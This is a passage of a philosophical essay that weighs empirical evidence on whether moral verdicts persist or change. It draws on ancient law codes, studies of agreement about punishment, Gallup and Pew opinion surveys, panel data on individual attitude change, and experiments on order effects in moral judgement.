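Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, objects that people often come to agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. They may give in to a skilful speaker or be afraid to stand out. In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif in the 1930s, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their estimates of its movement differed widely at first, but became similar once they had to give them in front of a group. Governments can also reward agreement or punish dissent. Non-Muslims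 in early Islamic states paid a special tax that they could avoid by converting, and Scandinavian nobles had political and financial reasons to become Christians. Later generations grew up with the new norms and accepted them as their own.

Defenders of Smith's argument reply that it would be a remarkable coincidence if such unrelated local causes had turned nearly every country against slavery. Hassan answers that one widespread cause could produce the whole pattern without any moral facts. Shaun Nichols, for instance, suggests that norms that fit people's emotional reactions are more likely to survive. Hassan thinks the possibility of such explanations is enough to defeat the argument. That seems too strong, because a possible alternative may still be less likely than the original explanation. But he is right that Smith needs evidence about why people changed their minds, not just a list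 of the changes.

The history of slavery contains evidence for both sides. Quakers in Pennsylvania gave up slave-owning after decades of argument, against the financial interests of many members, though by the end their meetings were also expelling those who refused. Parliament paid British slave-owners £20 million in compensation. Slave-owners in the American South gave up their slaves because an army defeated them, so argument can hardly explain the change.

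Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), denies that there is any convergence to explain, because he thinks people in different cultures and periods have agreed on basic values all along. This agreement must be very general if it includes both Bossuet and the Germantown Quakers. It would support the claim that broad principles survive moral revision, but it gives little reason to think that verdicts on particular conduct do.

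### How often do verdicts change?

People sometimes reverse their verdicts on common conduct, as the histories of slavery, interest and marriage show. They can do so even when they already have a relevant principle. The Quakers had the Golden Rule in 1688 but took almost ninety more years to forbid slave-owning among themselves.

Philosophers discuss these cases because the verdicts changed, so the cases can't show how frequent reversals are. Few people write about verdicts that stayed the same, such as Europeans' condemnation of pickpockets in 1500 and today. Klenk and colleagues also suspect that writers on moral revolutions mostly choose changes they regard as improvements. A collection of such cases will make change look more common and more beneficial than it is.

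Even with a complete record, the answer would depend on how one counted. The verdict that a man may beat his animals could be counted once, or separately for horses, oxen and dogs. Including every kind of theft that people have always condemned would make reversals seem rarer. Counting verdicts also ignores how many lives each one affects. For example, a list of 200 verdicts from South Carolina in 1850 would show 99.5% retention if later generations had overturned only the one on owning slaves, even though more than half the people in the state were enslaved.

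To estimate how often moral verdicts change, a researcher needs a list of verdicts compiled by someone who did not know which ones later generations would reject. Old law codes are among the few such lists that survive.

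## Ancient laws and present-day judgements of crime

A law code lists offences with their punishments, so it shows how seriously the lawmakers took one offence compared with another. Researchers can ask people today to judge the same offences without seeing the punishments, then check whether their ranking matches the code's. *Hammurabi in the genome* (Sznycer and Patrick, 2020) describes such a test using two codes from societies the participants knew little or nothing about.

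### Rating offences from Eshnunna and Tang China

Earlier studies found that people's ratings of crimes match the punishments in modern law. But the participants and the laws came from similar societies, so people might only have been repeating what they had picked up about their own legal system. Sznycer and Patrick therefore looked for unfamiliar codes. They ruled out those that survive only in fragments and those whose punishments, such as exile and burning, can't be measured on a single scale. They chose the Laws of Eshnunna, from a Mesopotamian city of about 3,800 years ago, which set fines in silver for many offences, and China's Tang Code, from about 1,400 years ago, which gives a price in copper for redeeming a punishment. For comparison, they used Pennsylvania's present criminal code.

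According to the University of Central Florida's *New Study Offers Clues to Origin of Laws*, the participants lived in the United States and India, and each rated offences from one of the three codes. Some imagined they were lawmakers and set a fine for each offence, while others set prison terms. Sznycer and Patrick excluded anyone who had attended law school. Writing for The Conversation, they give three examples of offences and fines from the Eshnunna code: biting out another man's eye (60 shekels of silver), seizing a boat by fraud (10 shekels), and failing to control an aggressive ox that then kills a slave (15 shekels).

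The more serious an offence seemed to participants, the heavier its punishment in the code tended to be. For example, participants agreed with the Tang lawmakers that beating someone to death in a fight is worse than gambling for goods. Sznycer and Patrick call the match with the ancient laws substantial but not perfect.

The main exception concerned slaves. Under the Tang Code, a master who killed an innocent slave faced a year of penal servitude, which he could redeem for 20 chin (Chinese pounds) of copper. Killing a person in a fight was punished by strangulation or a payment of 120 chin. Participants considered killing the slave very serious.

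Sznycer and Patrick conclude that criminal laws everywhere grow out of a sense of justice that is part of human nature and varies in some ways with local information. Their result does not require this explanation, because people in each society could learn separately that a death harms the victim more than a lost bet does. Either explanation suggests that the ranking of offences will last, so the result gives some support to moral correspondence as a forecast.

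Sznycer and Patrick chose codes for their punishments and state of preservation, so they did not select offences on which they already knew people would agree. But because they compared fines, they left out offences punished by death, such as a wife's adultery under the Laws of Eshnunna. Few people in Pennsylvania today would rank adultery as worse than biting out an eye, which those laws punished with a fine.

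### How much people agree today

Robinson and Kurzban's *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007) aimed to refute the view, once common among legal scholars, that ideas of deserved punishment are vague and vary widely from person to person. They gave people 24 cards, each describing something a man called John had done, and asked them to rank the cards by the punishment he deserved. The offences included theft, fraud, assault, robbery, rape and murder, and some cards added circumstances such as self-defence or mental illness. *Putting Desert in Its Place* (Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, 2013) reproduces cards from both ends of the scale. In one, John eats at an all-you-can-eat buffet and takes two pies away for a friend, against the rules, while in another he kidnaps, rapes, tortures and strangles an eight-year-old girl.

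Robinson and Kurzban measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Each person ranks the offences from mildest (rank 1) to gravest, and the ranks each offence receives are added up. W is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average, divided by the largest value that sum can have. Suppose four people rank three offences. If they all choose the same order, the totals are as far apart as possible, at 4, 8 and 12, and W is 1. If two people choose one order and the other two choose the reverse, every total is 8 and W is 0. If three people agree and the fourth swaps the two gravest offences, the totals are 4, 9 and 11, and W is (16 + 1 + 9)/(16 + 0 + 16), or about 0.81.

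For the 24 cards, W was 0.95, and Robinson reports in *Criminal Law's Core Principles* that participants agreed on 96% of all comparisons between two cards. Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*, compare this W with those from other studies. It was also 0.95 when people judged the brightness of groups of spots, 0.52 when readers of a travel magazine ranked eight destinations, and 0.095 when economists ranked the top twenty journals in their field.

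These comparisons make the agreement about crime look more surprising than it is. W depends on how different the items are, and stealing pies differs much more from murdering a child than one pleasant holiday does from another. If all 24 cards had described shoplifting, W would probably have been much lower. The participants were also quite alike, since 91% were white and 94% had at least a four-year degree.

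But other samples have given similar results. Robinson describes a 1970s study in which Graeme Newman asked 2,360 people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia to rate serious offences, and found general agreement about the order. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein gave twelve of Robinson and Kurzban's scenarios to 530 people online. W was 0.84 among the half who saw the scenarios unchanged. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein quote 0.88 for the original research, but that figure probably comes from Robinson and Kurzban's online repeat.

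The other half of the online participants saw extra facts in six of the scenarios. Without these facts, only 25% thought that John deserved more punishment for stealing a drill than for stealing a microwave oven. That rose to 81% when people learned that the drill thief had already served time for a similar theft. Extra facts about the offender hardly affected how people ranked the homicides. Agreement about ranking therefore seems stable for the gravest crimes but easily changed for lesser crimes that are similar in seriousness.

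### The same order with different verdicts

People can agree on how to rank offences while disagreeing about verdicts. Robinson and Kurzban's participants disagreed about whether taking the pies should be a crime, but nearly all gave it the same rank.

People also disagree about how much punishment an offence deserves. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked the same online participants to choose from thirty options ranging from no liability to the death penalty. For a scenario where a baby dies in a car, the range that should contain about 95% of answers ran from two weeks in prison to execution. In response to such findings, Jones and colleagues argue that each society first chooses its harshest punishment, and the ranking of offences then determines the other punishments. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein object that people are more likely to notice and resent an actual sentence than an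 offence's place in a ranking.

Their objection matters for moral correspondence because punishing someone is itself an act that can be right or wrong. In eighteenth-century England, a court could hang a person for stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house. Most people in England today agree with the judges of that time that theft is less serious than murder, but they would think the hanging monstrous, and so reverse the earlier verdict on what a court may do to a thief.

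For some offences, people disagree even about which are more serious. Robinson and Kurzban's second set of experiments used twelve scenarios on subjects such as drunk driving, drugs, prostitution and late-term abortion. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, who reviewed the work for Jotwell, reports that views varied widely on which of these crimes were worse and on how they compared with traditional offences. *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (Robinson, Jones and Kurzban, 2010) reports that 42% of participants assigned no liability for bestiality, 23% for prostitution and 22% for using marijuana, although all three were crimes at the time.

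Robinson (2013), in *Disagreements about Justice*, thinks people agree less about cases that depend more on culture, because they then rely on their own values and experience as well as intuition. If he is right, present disagreement may help predict which verdicts will change. For example, about half of American states have since legalised marijuana use by adults, while theft remains illegal in all of them.

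### A core defined by agreement

Robinson and Kurzban argue that people agree on a "core" of wrongs: physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions. In *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010) object that this ignores research showing deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are.

Such disagreement occurs inside the core too. In *A Core of Agreement*, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) note that Americans disagree about whether a battered woman who kills her husband in his sleep is a murderer, whether a student who continues with sex although the woman repeatedly objects is a rapist, and whether friends may share digital copies of songs. Americans who disagree on these cases may all think that murder, rape and theft are wrong, but they differ about which acts those words cover.

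Robinson and colleagues reply that they never claimed otherwise. In their view, the core is "by definition" whatever people of different backgrounds strongly agree on, and research has to establish what belongs to it. They built the 24 scenarios only from principles they knew almost everyone accepts, such as that injuring a person is worse than damaging property and causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly. One scenario describes the theft of a clock radio from a car. If the thief had taken the ashes of the owner's father instead, they say, people would have agreed less, because people differ in how much they value ashes.

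They also say they meant only to refute the belief that people agree about nothing when judging individual cases. One set of cases with high agreement is enough for that. They challenge their critics to produce the same agreement using scenarios about drugs or prostitution, which they think is impossible.

Braman and colleagues answer that a measure that leaves out every disputed feature can't explain who condemns what in real disputes. People who accept the same rule against killing may still see a particular killing differently, because their values affect what they see as intention, cause or harm. If a woman kills her husband while he sleeps, for example, her supporters may see him as a continuing threat, and her critics may see only a defenceless man.

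Both sides are partly right. The core includes violence and theft but leaves out much of sexual morality, which is a real discovery because no definition could have settled it in advance. But the claim that people agree about the core is true by definition, like the claim in the first section that successive theories in "mature" sciences correspond. The thesis that moral revisions preserve ordinary verdicts is also true by definition, and therefore uninformative, if only agreed cases count as ordinary.

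The core's share of actual crime is also unclear. Robinson says the kinds of offences in the scenarios make up 94.9% of those committed in the United States. That figure comes from a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime, so it leaves out drug use, prostitution and most other offences without an individual victim. A theft of a common type can also have disputed features, as the example of the ashes shows.

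Robinson and colleagues think core judgements are very hard to change. They argue that people with different incomes, religions and politics make the same judgements, so ordinary differences in experience must have little effect on them. One example is the judgement that murder deserves more punishment than attempted murder. In one study 97.3% of participants agreed, although the difference between the two crimes may depend only on whether the victim happened to bend down as the gun went off. Law professors present the case against this judgement every year and persuade a minority of their students.

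Agreement at one time is weak evidence that a judgement will last. Medieval theologians unanimously condemned lending at interest, but the verdict later changed. The match between the judgements in the Laws of Eshnunna and those of people living almost four thousand years later is better evidence, because they agree despite the changes in between.

Even if core judgements are stable, they can help overturn other verdicts. Robinson and colleagues advise reformers to compare the conduct they oppose with conduct that core judgements already condemn, for instance by emphasising that domestic violence is violence. The Germantown Quakers had already done this when they compared buying enslaved Africans to buying stolen goods.

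### What a rank correlation hides

Sznycer and Patrick did not select offences based on whether ancient laws and present-day judgements agreed, so their comparison could reveal a large change in a moral judgement, as it did for the killing of slaves. But a researcher who looked only at the overall correlation could easily miss such a change.

Suppose an old code and a group of present-day people each rank the same 24 offences from mildest to gravest. The code puts the killing of a slave second from the bottom, and the people put it at the top. They keep all the other offences in the code's order. The usual measure of similarity between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

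1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of offences, and D is the sum of the squared differences between each offence's two ranks. The killing of a slave moves from rank 2 to rank 24, which adds 22², or 484, to D. Each of the 22 offences it passes moves down one place and adds 1, and the mildest offence keeps its rank. D is therefore 506, and the correlation is 1 − 3,036/13,800, or 0.78.

Most researchers would call that a strong correlation. The two rankings also agree on 254 of the 276 pairs, or 92%. The 22 pairs on which they disagree all involve the killing of a slave, but a reader could not tell that from either figure. Even with the 96% agreement in Robinson and Kurzban's study, one offence could be eleven places out of line if all the disagreement concerned it.

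The position of the offence in this example is not far-fetched. Under the Tang Code, the punishment for killing a blameless slave was only one step above the punishment for gambling:

| Offence | Punishment under the Tang Code |
|---|---|
| Gambling for goods | 100 blows with a heavy stick |
| A master kills a slave who has done nothing wrong | One year of penal servitude |
| Someone kills another person in a fight | Strangulation |
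| A slave kills his master by accident | Strangulation |
| A child curses a parent | Strangulation |

A present-day reader can easily accept the order of the first and third rows. The other three rows depend on the relationship between the offender and the victim. Lawmakers took a death much less seriously if a master had killed his slave, and much more seriously if a slave had killed his master. Under the Laws of Eshnunna, a man who ignored a warning about his ox paid 40 shekels if it killed a free man and 15 if it killed a slave.

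The evidence therefore supports limited retention of earlier verdicts. People today rank standard offences roughly as ancient lawmakers did, provided that the offender and the victim are both recognised members of society and neither has authority over the other. But they have not kept the ancient view of who counts as a recognised member. The Tang lawmakers gave a slave's life some value, but much less than most people would now.

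The abolition of slavery would not lower the correlation, because a comparison of punishments can include only acts that the old code punished. Neither code made owning a slave an offence, though the Laws of Eshnunna forbade a slave to leave through the city gate without his owner.

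## Opinion surveys on moral questions

Opinion surveys record the judgements of ordinary people and can cover acts that no law forbids, whereas law codes record lawmakers' judgements about acts they wanted to punish. When pollsters repeat a question for decades, they can also see which verdicts change and how quickly. But the main American series go back only about fifty years, and pollsters decide which questions to ask.

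### What Americans accept

Every May since 2001, the polling company Gallup has asked American adults about a list of behaviours, which now has 20 items. Interviewers ask people whether they think each behaviour is "morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether it should be legal. For *Values and Beliefs* (2026), Gallup telephoned 1,001 adults. About 750 people answered each item, and Gallup reports a margin of error of 5 percentage points per item. The table combines figures from several Gallup reports, chiefly *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* and *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

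| Behaviour | Called it acceptable in an early poll | Called it acceptable in the latest poll |
|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% (2001) | 62% (2026) |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 45% (2001) | 58% (2026) |
| Divorce | 66% (2005) | 74% (2026) |
| Birth control | 91% (2013) | 83% (2026) |
| Gambling | 63% (2001) | 57% (2026) |
| The death penalty | 63% (2001) | 52% (2026) |
| Cloning animals | 35% (2005) | 27% (2026) |
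| Extramarital affairs | 7% (2001) | 8% (2025) |

Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations has changed more than acceptance of almost any other behaviour on Gallup's list. Extramarital affairs were still among the least accepted behaviours in 2026, and their acceptance has hardly changed. Many other verdicts were stable for years at a time. Newport and Himelfarb (2013), in *In U.S., Record-High Say Gay, Lesbian Relations Morally OK*, found that acceptance of 10 of 19 behaviours had moved less than five points since Gallup first asked about them.

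A percentage can change a lot without changing the majority's verdict. Gallup published figures for 16 behaviours in 2005, and on 12 of them the larger group of Americans held the same view in 2026. On gay or lesbian relations and on abortion, the larger group had gone from condemning to accepting. Americans were almost evenly split on doctor-assisted suicide in both years. By 2026 they were also almost evenly split on medical testing on animals, which two-thirds had accepted in 2005.

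### The declines of 2026

Between May 2025 and May 2026, acceptance fell by six to nine points for five behaviours: birth control, having a baby outside marriage, gambling, sex between teenagers, and cloning animals. Chance alone would produce about one apparently significant change among 20 items, so five is hard to dismiss. But many of the same people answered several items, so if the sample happened to include too many disapproving people, several figures would have dropped together.

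The declines don't fit steady liberalization. A straight line through Gallup's figures for acceptance of gay or lesbian relations in 2001 (40%) and 2022 (71%) would have reached 77% in 2026, but the actual figure was 62%. Verdicts that seemed stable were also hard to forecast. In 2025 Gallup listed six behaviours whose acceptance had not changed significantly since the first poll. A year later, acceptance of three of them (birth control, gambling and cloning animals) had fallen to record lows.

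In 2026, acceptance also reached record lows for the death penalty and medical testing on animals, both of which Republicans accept more often than Democrats do, so the year's changes were not simply a conservative turn. On gay or lesbian relations, however, Republicans account for most of the decline. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that acceptance has fallen by 21 points among Republicans since 2022, to 35%, and by eight points among independents, with no meaningful change among Democrats. Americans overall still accept most of the listed behaviours more often than they did 25 years ago.

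### Other countries

Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) covers nine behaviours in 25 countries. Most adults in every country called affairs morally unacceptable, from 53% in France to 92% in Indonesia and Turkey. The share calling homosexuality morally unacceptable varied far more, from 5% in Germany and Sweden to 96% in Nigeria.

Pew had asked some of the same questions in 22 of these countries in 2013. By 2025, condemnation of divorce had fallen in half of them. The share of people who said divorce was wrong fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya but rose from 53% to 65% in India, where most of the increase came from women. Views on alcohol, gambling, contraception and affairs did not shift in a common direction across countries.

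### A theory of which opinions gain ground

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, argue that one can forecast such changes from the arguments people use. Their theory has four assumptions:

- People regularly hear arguments for different opinions, from one another or from the media.
- Nearly everyone cares about arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, but only conservatives also care about arguments from loyalty, authority and purity.
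- People agree about which arguments can support which opinion, even when they disagree about the opinion.
- People are more likely to change their minds when they hear an argument of a kind they care about.

If these assumptions are right, an opinion should become more common when arguments from harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion. To measure this, the researchers show people a list of general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", and ask which ones could justify each side. If 60% tick that argument as a reason to allow gay marriage and 10% as a reason to forbid it, the difference is 0.5. An opinion's argument advantage is the average of these differences over all the arguments of the widely accepted kinds, and ranges from −1 to 1.

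Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, model how an opinion spreads when arguments from harm, fairness and liberty favour it. "Liberals" in the model respond best to these arguments, while "conservatives" respond equally to all kinds. If each group has 1,000 people, evenly split on a question, and each person hears one argument from someone chosen at random, 250 liberals with the less favoured opinion will hear an argument for the favoured one. If it persuades one in five, 50 switch. Another 250 liberals hold the favoured opinion and hear an argument against it, but they care less about this kind of argument, so perhaps one in ten switch, or 25. Overall, the favoured opinion gains 25 liberals. Among the conservatives, 50 switch in each direction, so the split stays even.

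In the next round, however, more liberals hold the favoured opinion, so the conservatives hear it slightly more often and two or three of them adopt it. Both groups drift in the same direction, with the conservatives behind. The drift is faster if the argument advantage is larger or the population has more liberals.

### How well the forecasts did

The 2022 paper first tests the theory on old data from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about moral and political questions since 1972. Starting from the opinions people held in 2010, the researchers forecast 63 opinions for 2018. Their root-mean-square error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for predicting no change and 5.3 for extending past trends. But participants rated the arguments after much of the change had happened. People may learn better arguments for an opinion once it becomes popular, so popularity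 could explain the argument advantage rather than the reverse.

Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson published forecasts for 102 opinions up to 2030, and the 2021 survey covered 60 of them. They report that their forecasts got the direction right for 68% of these opinions, compared with 60% for predictions based on past trends and 50% for guessing. The forecasts explained only 13% of the variation in how much opinions moved. When they left out 14 questions connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, the figures rose to 76% and 39%. They had not planned this exclusion, so the first pair of figures is the fairer test. The pandemic also forced a switch from in-person interviews to online questionnaires, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. These changes may have distorted the results in either direction.

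The 2025 study applied the theory to 33 issues in 94 societies. The correlation between argument advantage and change in opinion was 0.63, which is strong for a theory that leaves out wars, laws and economic growth. The theory was less successful at predicting the direction of change. According to the study's full data, opinion moved in the predicted direction on 19 issues and in the opposite direction on 11. The other three had no argument advantage or no measurable change. The forecasts were most accurate on sex, marriage and the end of life. One of the clearest failures was on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Fairness arguments favour equal rights, but support for equal rights fell. The theory also implied that people would become less willing to justify parents who beat their children, but across 35 countries they became slightly more willing.

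Recent American opinion also fits the model poorly. In the 2025 study, acceptance of homosexuality had the largest argument advantage of any opinion, so it should have kept rising. In the model, conservatives also cannot move away from a favoured opinion while more liberals than conservatives hold it. Yet acceptance among Republicans has fallen a long way since 2022. Some of the Republicans who accepted gay relations may have left the party, and four years is a short time for a theory about long-run trends. Still, nothing in the model could produce such a fall, so it probably leaves out the influence of party leaders or political events.

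### The same reasons for new verdicts

The theory implies that people can change their verdicts without learning to care about anything new. In the model, the arguments stay the same and only the number of people who hold each opinion changes. For example, a man who opposed gay marriage because of tradition, but already believed the law should treat people equally, may come to support it by applying that principle.

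Some evidence suggests that the reasons are widely shared. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* says that almost everyone values arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, and that almost nobody values the other kinds more highly. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* compared people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Brazil and found strong agreement about which arguments support which side. Americans and Greeks in the 2025 study also gave nearly identical ratings. Experiments on whether such arguments persuade people have had mixed results, though *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, which covered nine issues, supports the theory.

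This resembles the case of slavery, where the Golden Rule outlasted the verdict that people could own slaves. But agreement between countries today does not show that people in 1950 would have rated the arguments the same way, and Strimling and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this directly. "Do not act unfairly", like "act justly", is also too vague to settle particular cases. So the surveys support the claim that broad kinds of reason survive, which is weaker than the claim that principles do.

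### Do people change their minds?

A society's verdicts can change even if nobody in it changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views grow up. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines how often individuals change, using General Social Survey interviews in which the same people answered the same questions three times over four years. It covers 183 items on attitudes and behaviour between 2006 and 2014.

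Suppose a woman says in 2006 that sex before marriage is wrong and in 2008 that it isn't. If she has really changed her mind, her answer in 2010 should resemble the one from 2008. If she has a settled view and the 2008 answer was a passing mood or a mistake, the answer from 2006 should be just as good a guide. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

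Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The important number is φ, which is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally informative, as they would be if people had settled views, and approaches 1 if changes persist.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of these changes had lasted, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference of 18 people is less than 1% of the sample, although this question showed more lasting change than three-quarters of the others.

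Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 items, or about 40%. On most of the others, lasting changes involved less than 1% of people, and they never involved more than 5%. The main exception among moral questions was gay rights, where all six items showed lasting change. Public behaviour, such as going to church or joining a political party, also changed more lastingly than private attitudes. Age made a consistent difference on 22 items, and on most of these, people aged 30 or under changed more than older people. For instance, views on letting terminally ill patients die showed lasting change only among the young.

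The method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone's answers by the same amount. In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used models that allow the average answer to change. They analysed each group of interviewees separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled views better explained 71% of the sets, lasting change better explained 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. "Settled" means that people tend to return to the same answer, not that they always give it. The results also cover only four years, so they don't show how much people change over a lifetime.

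Generational replacement can raise acceptance of a behaviour even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that over about twenty years young people replace a third of the adult population, and that 80% of them accept the behaviour, compared with 30% of those who died. Acceptance will rise by about 17 points. That would be enough to explain many of the changes in Gallup's series, but not the 31-point rise in acceptance of gay relations between 2001 and 2022, or the seven-point fall in acceptance of birth control in a single year. If Kiley and Vaisey are right about settled views, part of that fall may be temporary.

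Attitudes to assisted dying are a clearer case of generational replacement. In an analysis of the General Social Survey, Downey found that more than 40% of people in the earliest generations opposed letting doctors end the life of an incurably ill patient who asks for it, compared with about 20% of those born in 2006. Within generations, opposition has generally risen since 1990, so the overall decline comes entirely from younger people replacing older ones. Downey suggests that the laws in force when people are young may shape their moral views, but the data are insufficient to confirm this.

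These findings limit what argument can explain. Strimling and colleagues describe people persuading one another within a generation, but Kiley and Vaisey found that few adults were lastingly persuaded. Both could be partly right if arguments mostly influence teenagers and young adults. Moral correspondence would then hold better for individuals than for societies, because most people would keep their verdicts for life but their grandchildren would reach different ones.

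### The questions pollsters leave out

Pollsters mostly ask about matters on which people disagree. In a report on 15 behaviours, Pew Research Center explains that it did not focus on acts that nearly everyone would condemn, "like murder or stealing", or that everyone would accept, such as asking for directions. Gallup's 20 items don't include theft, fraud or breaking a promise either. This makes sense for a polling company, because a question that everyone answers the same way is a waste of money. But disputed verdicts are probably the most likely to change, so a list of them overstates how much of morality is changing.

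As with the historical reversals, the percentage of verdicts preserved can depend heavily on which verdicts are counted. On Gallup's 2005 list, 12 of 16 majority verdicts (75%) were the same in 2026. If the list had also included 84 undisputed acts, such as stealing from a friend, and none of those verdicts had changed, the figure would have been 96%.

A few survey questions come closer to everyday wrongdoing. One is about affairs, which usually involve betraying someone. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on the morality of married people having an affair* reports that 93% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats condemn them, with almost no difference between age groups. The global data in the 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues include two questions about honesty. Views on lying were fairly stable. In 38 countries, the odds that a person would justify it (the number who would, divided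 by the number who would not) fell by about 7% per decade. For comparison, the odds of justifying homosexuality nearly doubled. But in 16 countries, the odds of justifying keeping money one has found rose by about 40% per decade.

Pollsters can also miss changes by dropping a question once people agree about it. Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A researcher who looked only at recent questions would miss this change.

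Gallup added a question about changing one's gender only in 2021, when Americans were already arguing about it. Its list of moral questions covers fur, medical testing on animals and animal cloning, but not eating meat. If most Americans come to condemn eating meat, Gallup's present series will contain no record of the earlier verdict.

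## Experiments on how people revise their moral judgements

Surveys record which verdicts people give up, but not what happened in their minds when they did. In an experiment, psychologists can create a conflict by asking people to judge a case that contradicts a principle they accept. They then check whether people change the principle or their judgement of the case.

### A counterexample to a principle

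*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) studied the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this principle, often strongly, but nearly everyone also thinks it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient for organs that would save five others.

In their first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. About half of them read the surgeon story last, and the others never read it. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember and repeat an answer. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated it again. Among these 67, those who had judged the surgeon agreed less with the principle than those who had not, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59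 after the delay.

Such differences can also be expressed as the chance that a random person who had not judged the surgeon agreed more with the principle than a random person who had. This chance would be 50% if the story made no difference. Horne and colleagues calculated it directly in a second experiment, which had 373 people at the start and 117 at the follow-up. The figures below for the first experiment are conversions that assume ratings follow a bell curve.

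| Experiment | When people rated the principle | Chance that someone who had not judged the surgeon agreed more |
|---|---|---|
| First | Immediately | 71% |
| First | Again, about six hours later | 66% |
| Second | Immediately | 82% |
| Second | Again, later that day | 80% |
| Second | Only later that day | 67% |

The last row is the most informative because nobody had asked these people about the principle right after the story, so they had no earlier answer to be consistent with. But each comparison involved fewer than 70 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

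It is less clear that people gave up something they had believed. Horne and colleagues admit that some may have agreed to "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing anyone. Lerner and Leslie (2013) point out that people often accept false generalizations such as "All ducks lay eggs", and use this to argue against favouring principles over judgements of cases. Someone reminded that male ducks lay no eggs learns nothing new about ducks. The surgeon case may similarly have reminded people of an exception they would always have made.

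The design also favoured keeping the verdict over keeping the principle. Horne and colleagues picked a case on which almost everyone agrees, and they did not test whether thinking about the principle first would make people more tolerant of the surgeon. They suspect that people with very strong convictions, especially ones they have expressed in public, might keep the principle and deny that it applies to the case.

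### When one case changes the verdict on another

Two verdicts can also conflict, as in the trolley cases, where most people think a bystander may throw the switch but must not push the man off the bridge. People who judge the switch first usually approve of throwing it and still condemn pushing. People who judge pushing first rate throwing the switch as morally worse than they otherwise would, but the order hardly affects the verdict on pushing.

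Psychologists have proposed several explanations for this order effect. Imagining a man being pushed to his death may provoke an emotion that carries over to the next case, or it may draw attention to the victim's part in the chain of events. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that a description of how people make moral judgements is incomplete unless it includes such effects.

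Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested how the order of cases affects the moral judgements of professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. They used trolley cases and pairs such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home safely by luck. The order affected all three groups about equally, even though philosophers have known these cases for years.

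Order also affected which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers who had judged pushing first were more likely to treat the two trolley cases alike, and then to reject the doctrine. Order did not affect non-philosophers' views of the doctrine. It did affect their views of a different principle, about harming and failing to help, but not philosophers' views of that principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore consider the evidence about principles tentative.

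In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of each case. This did not reduce the effect of order. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand.

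The wording of a problem also affected people's answers. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and officials can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. People are more willing to gamble if the certain option is described as 600 deaths, although the outcome is the same, and philosophers were as susceptible to this as anyone else. Fifteen seconds is a very short time to reflect, but the experts had presumably been thinking about trolley problems for years. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgements.

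This finding is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because its result may depend on which case philosophers happen to consider first. It also shows that people hold on to the verdict they feel more strongly about and adjust the other one.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

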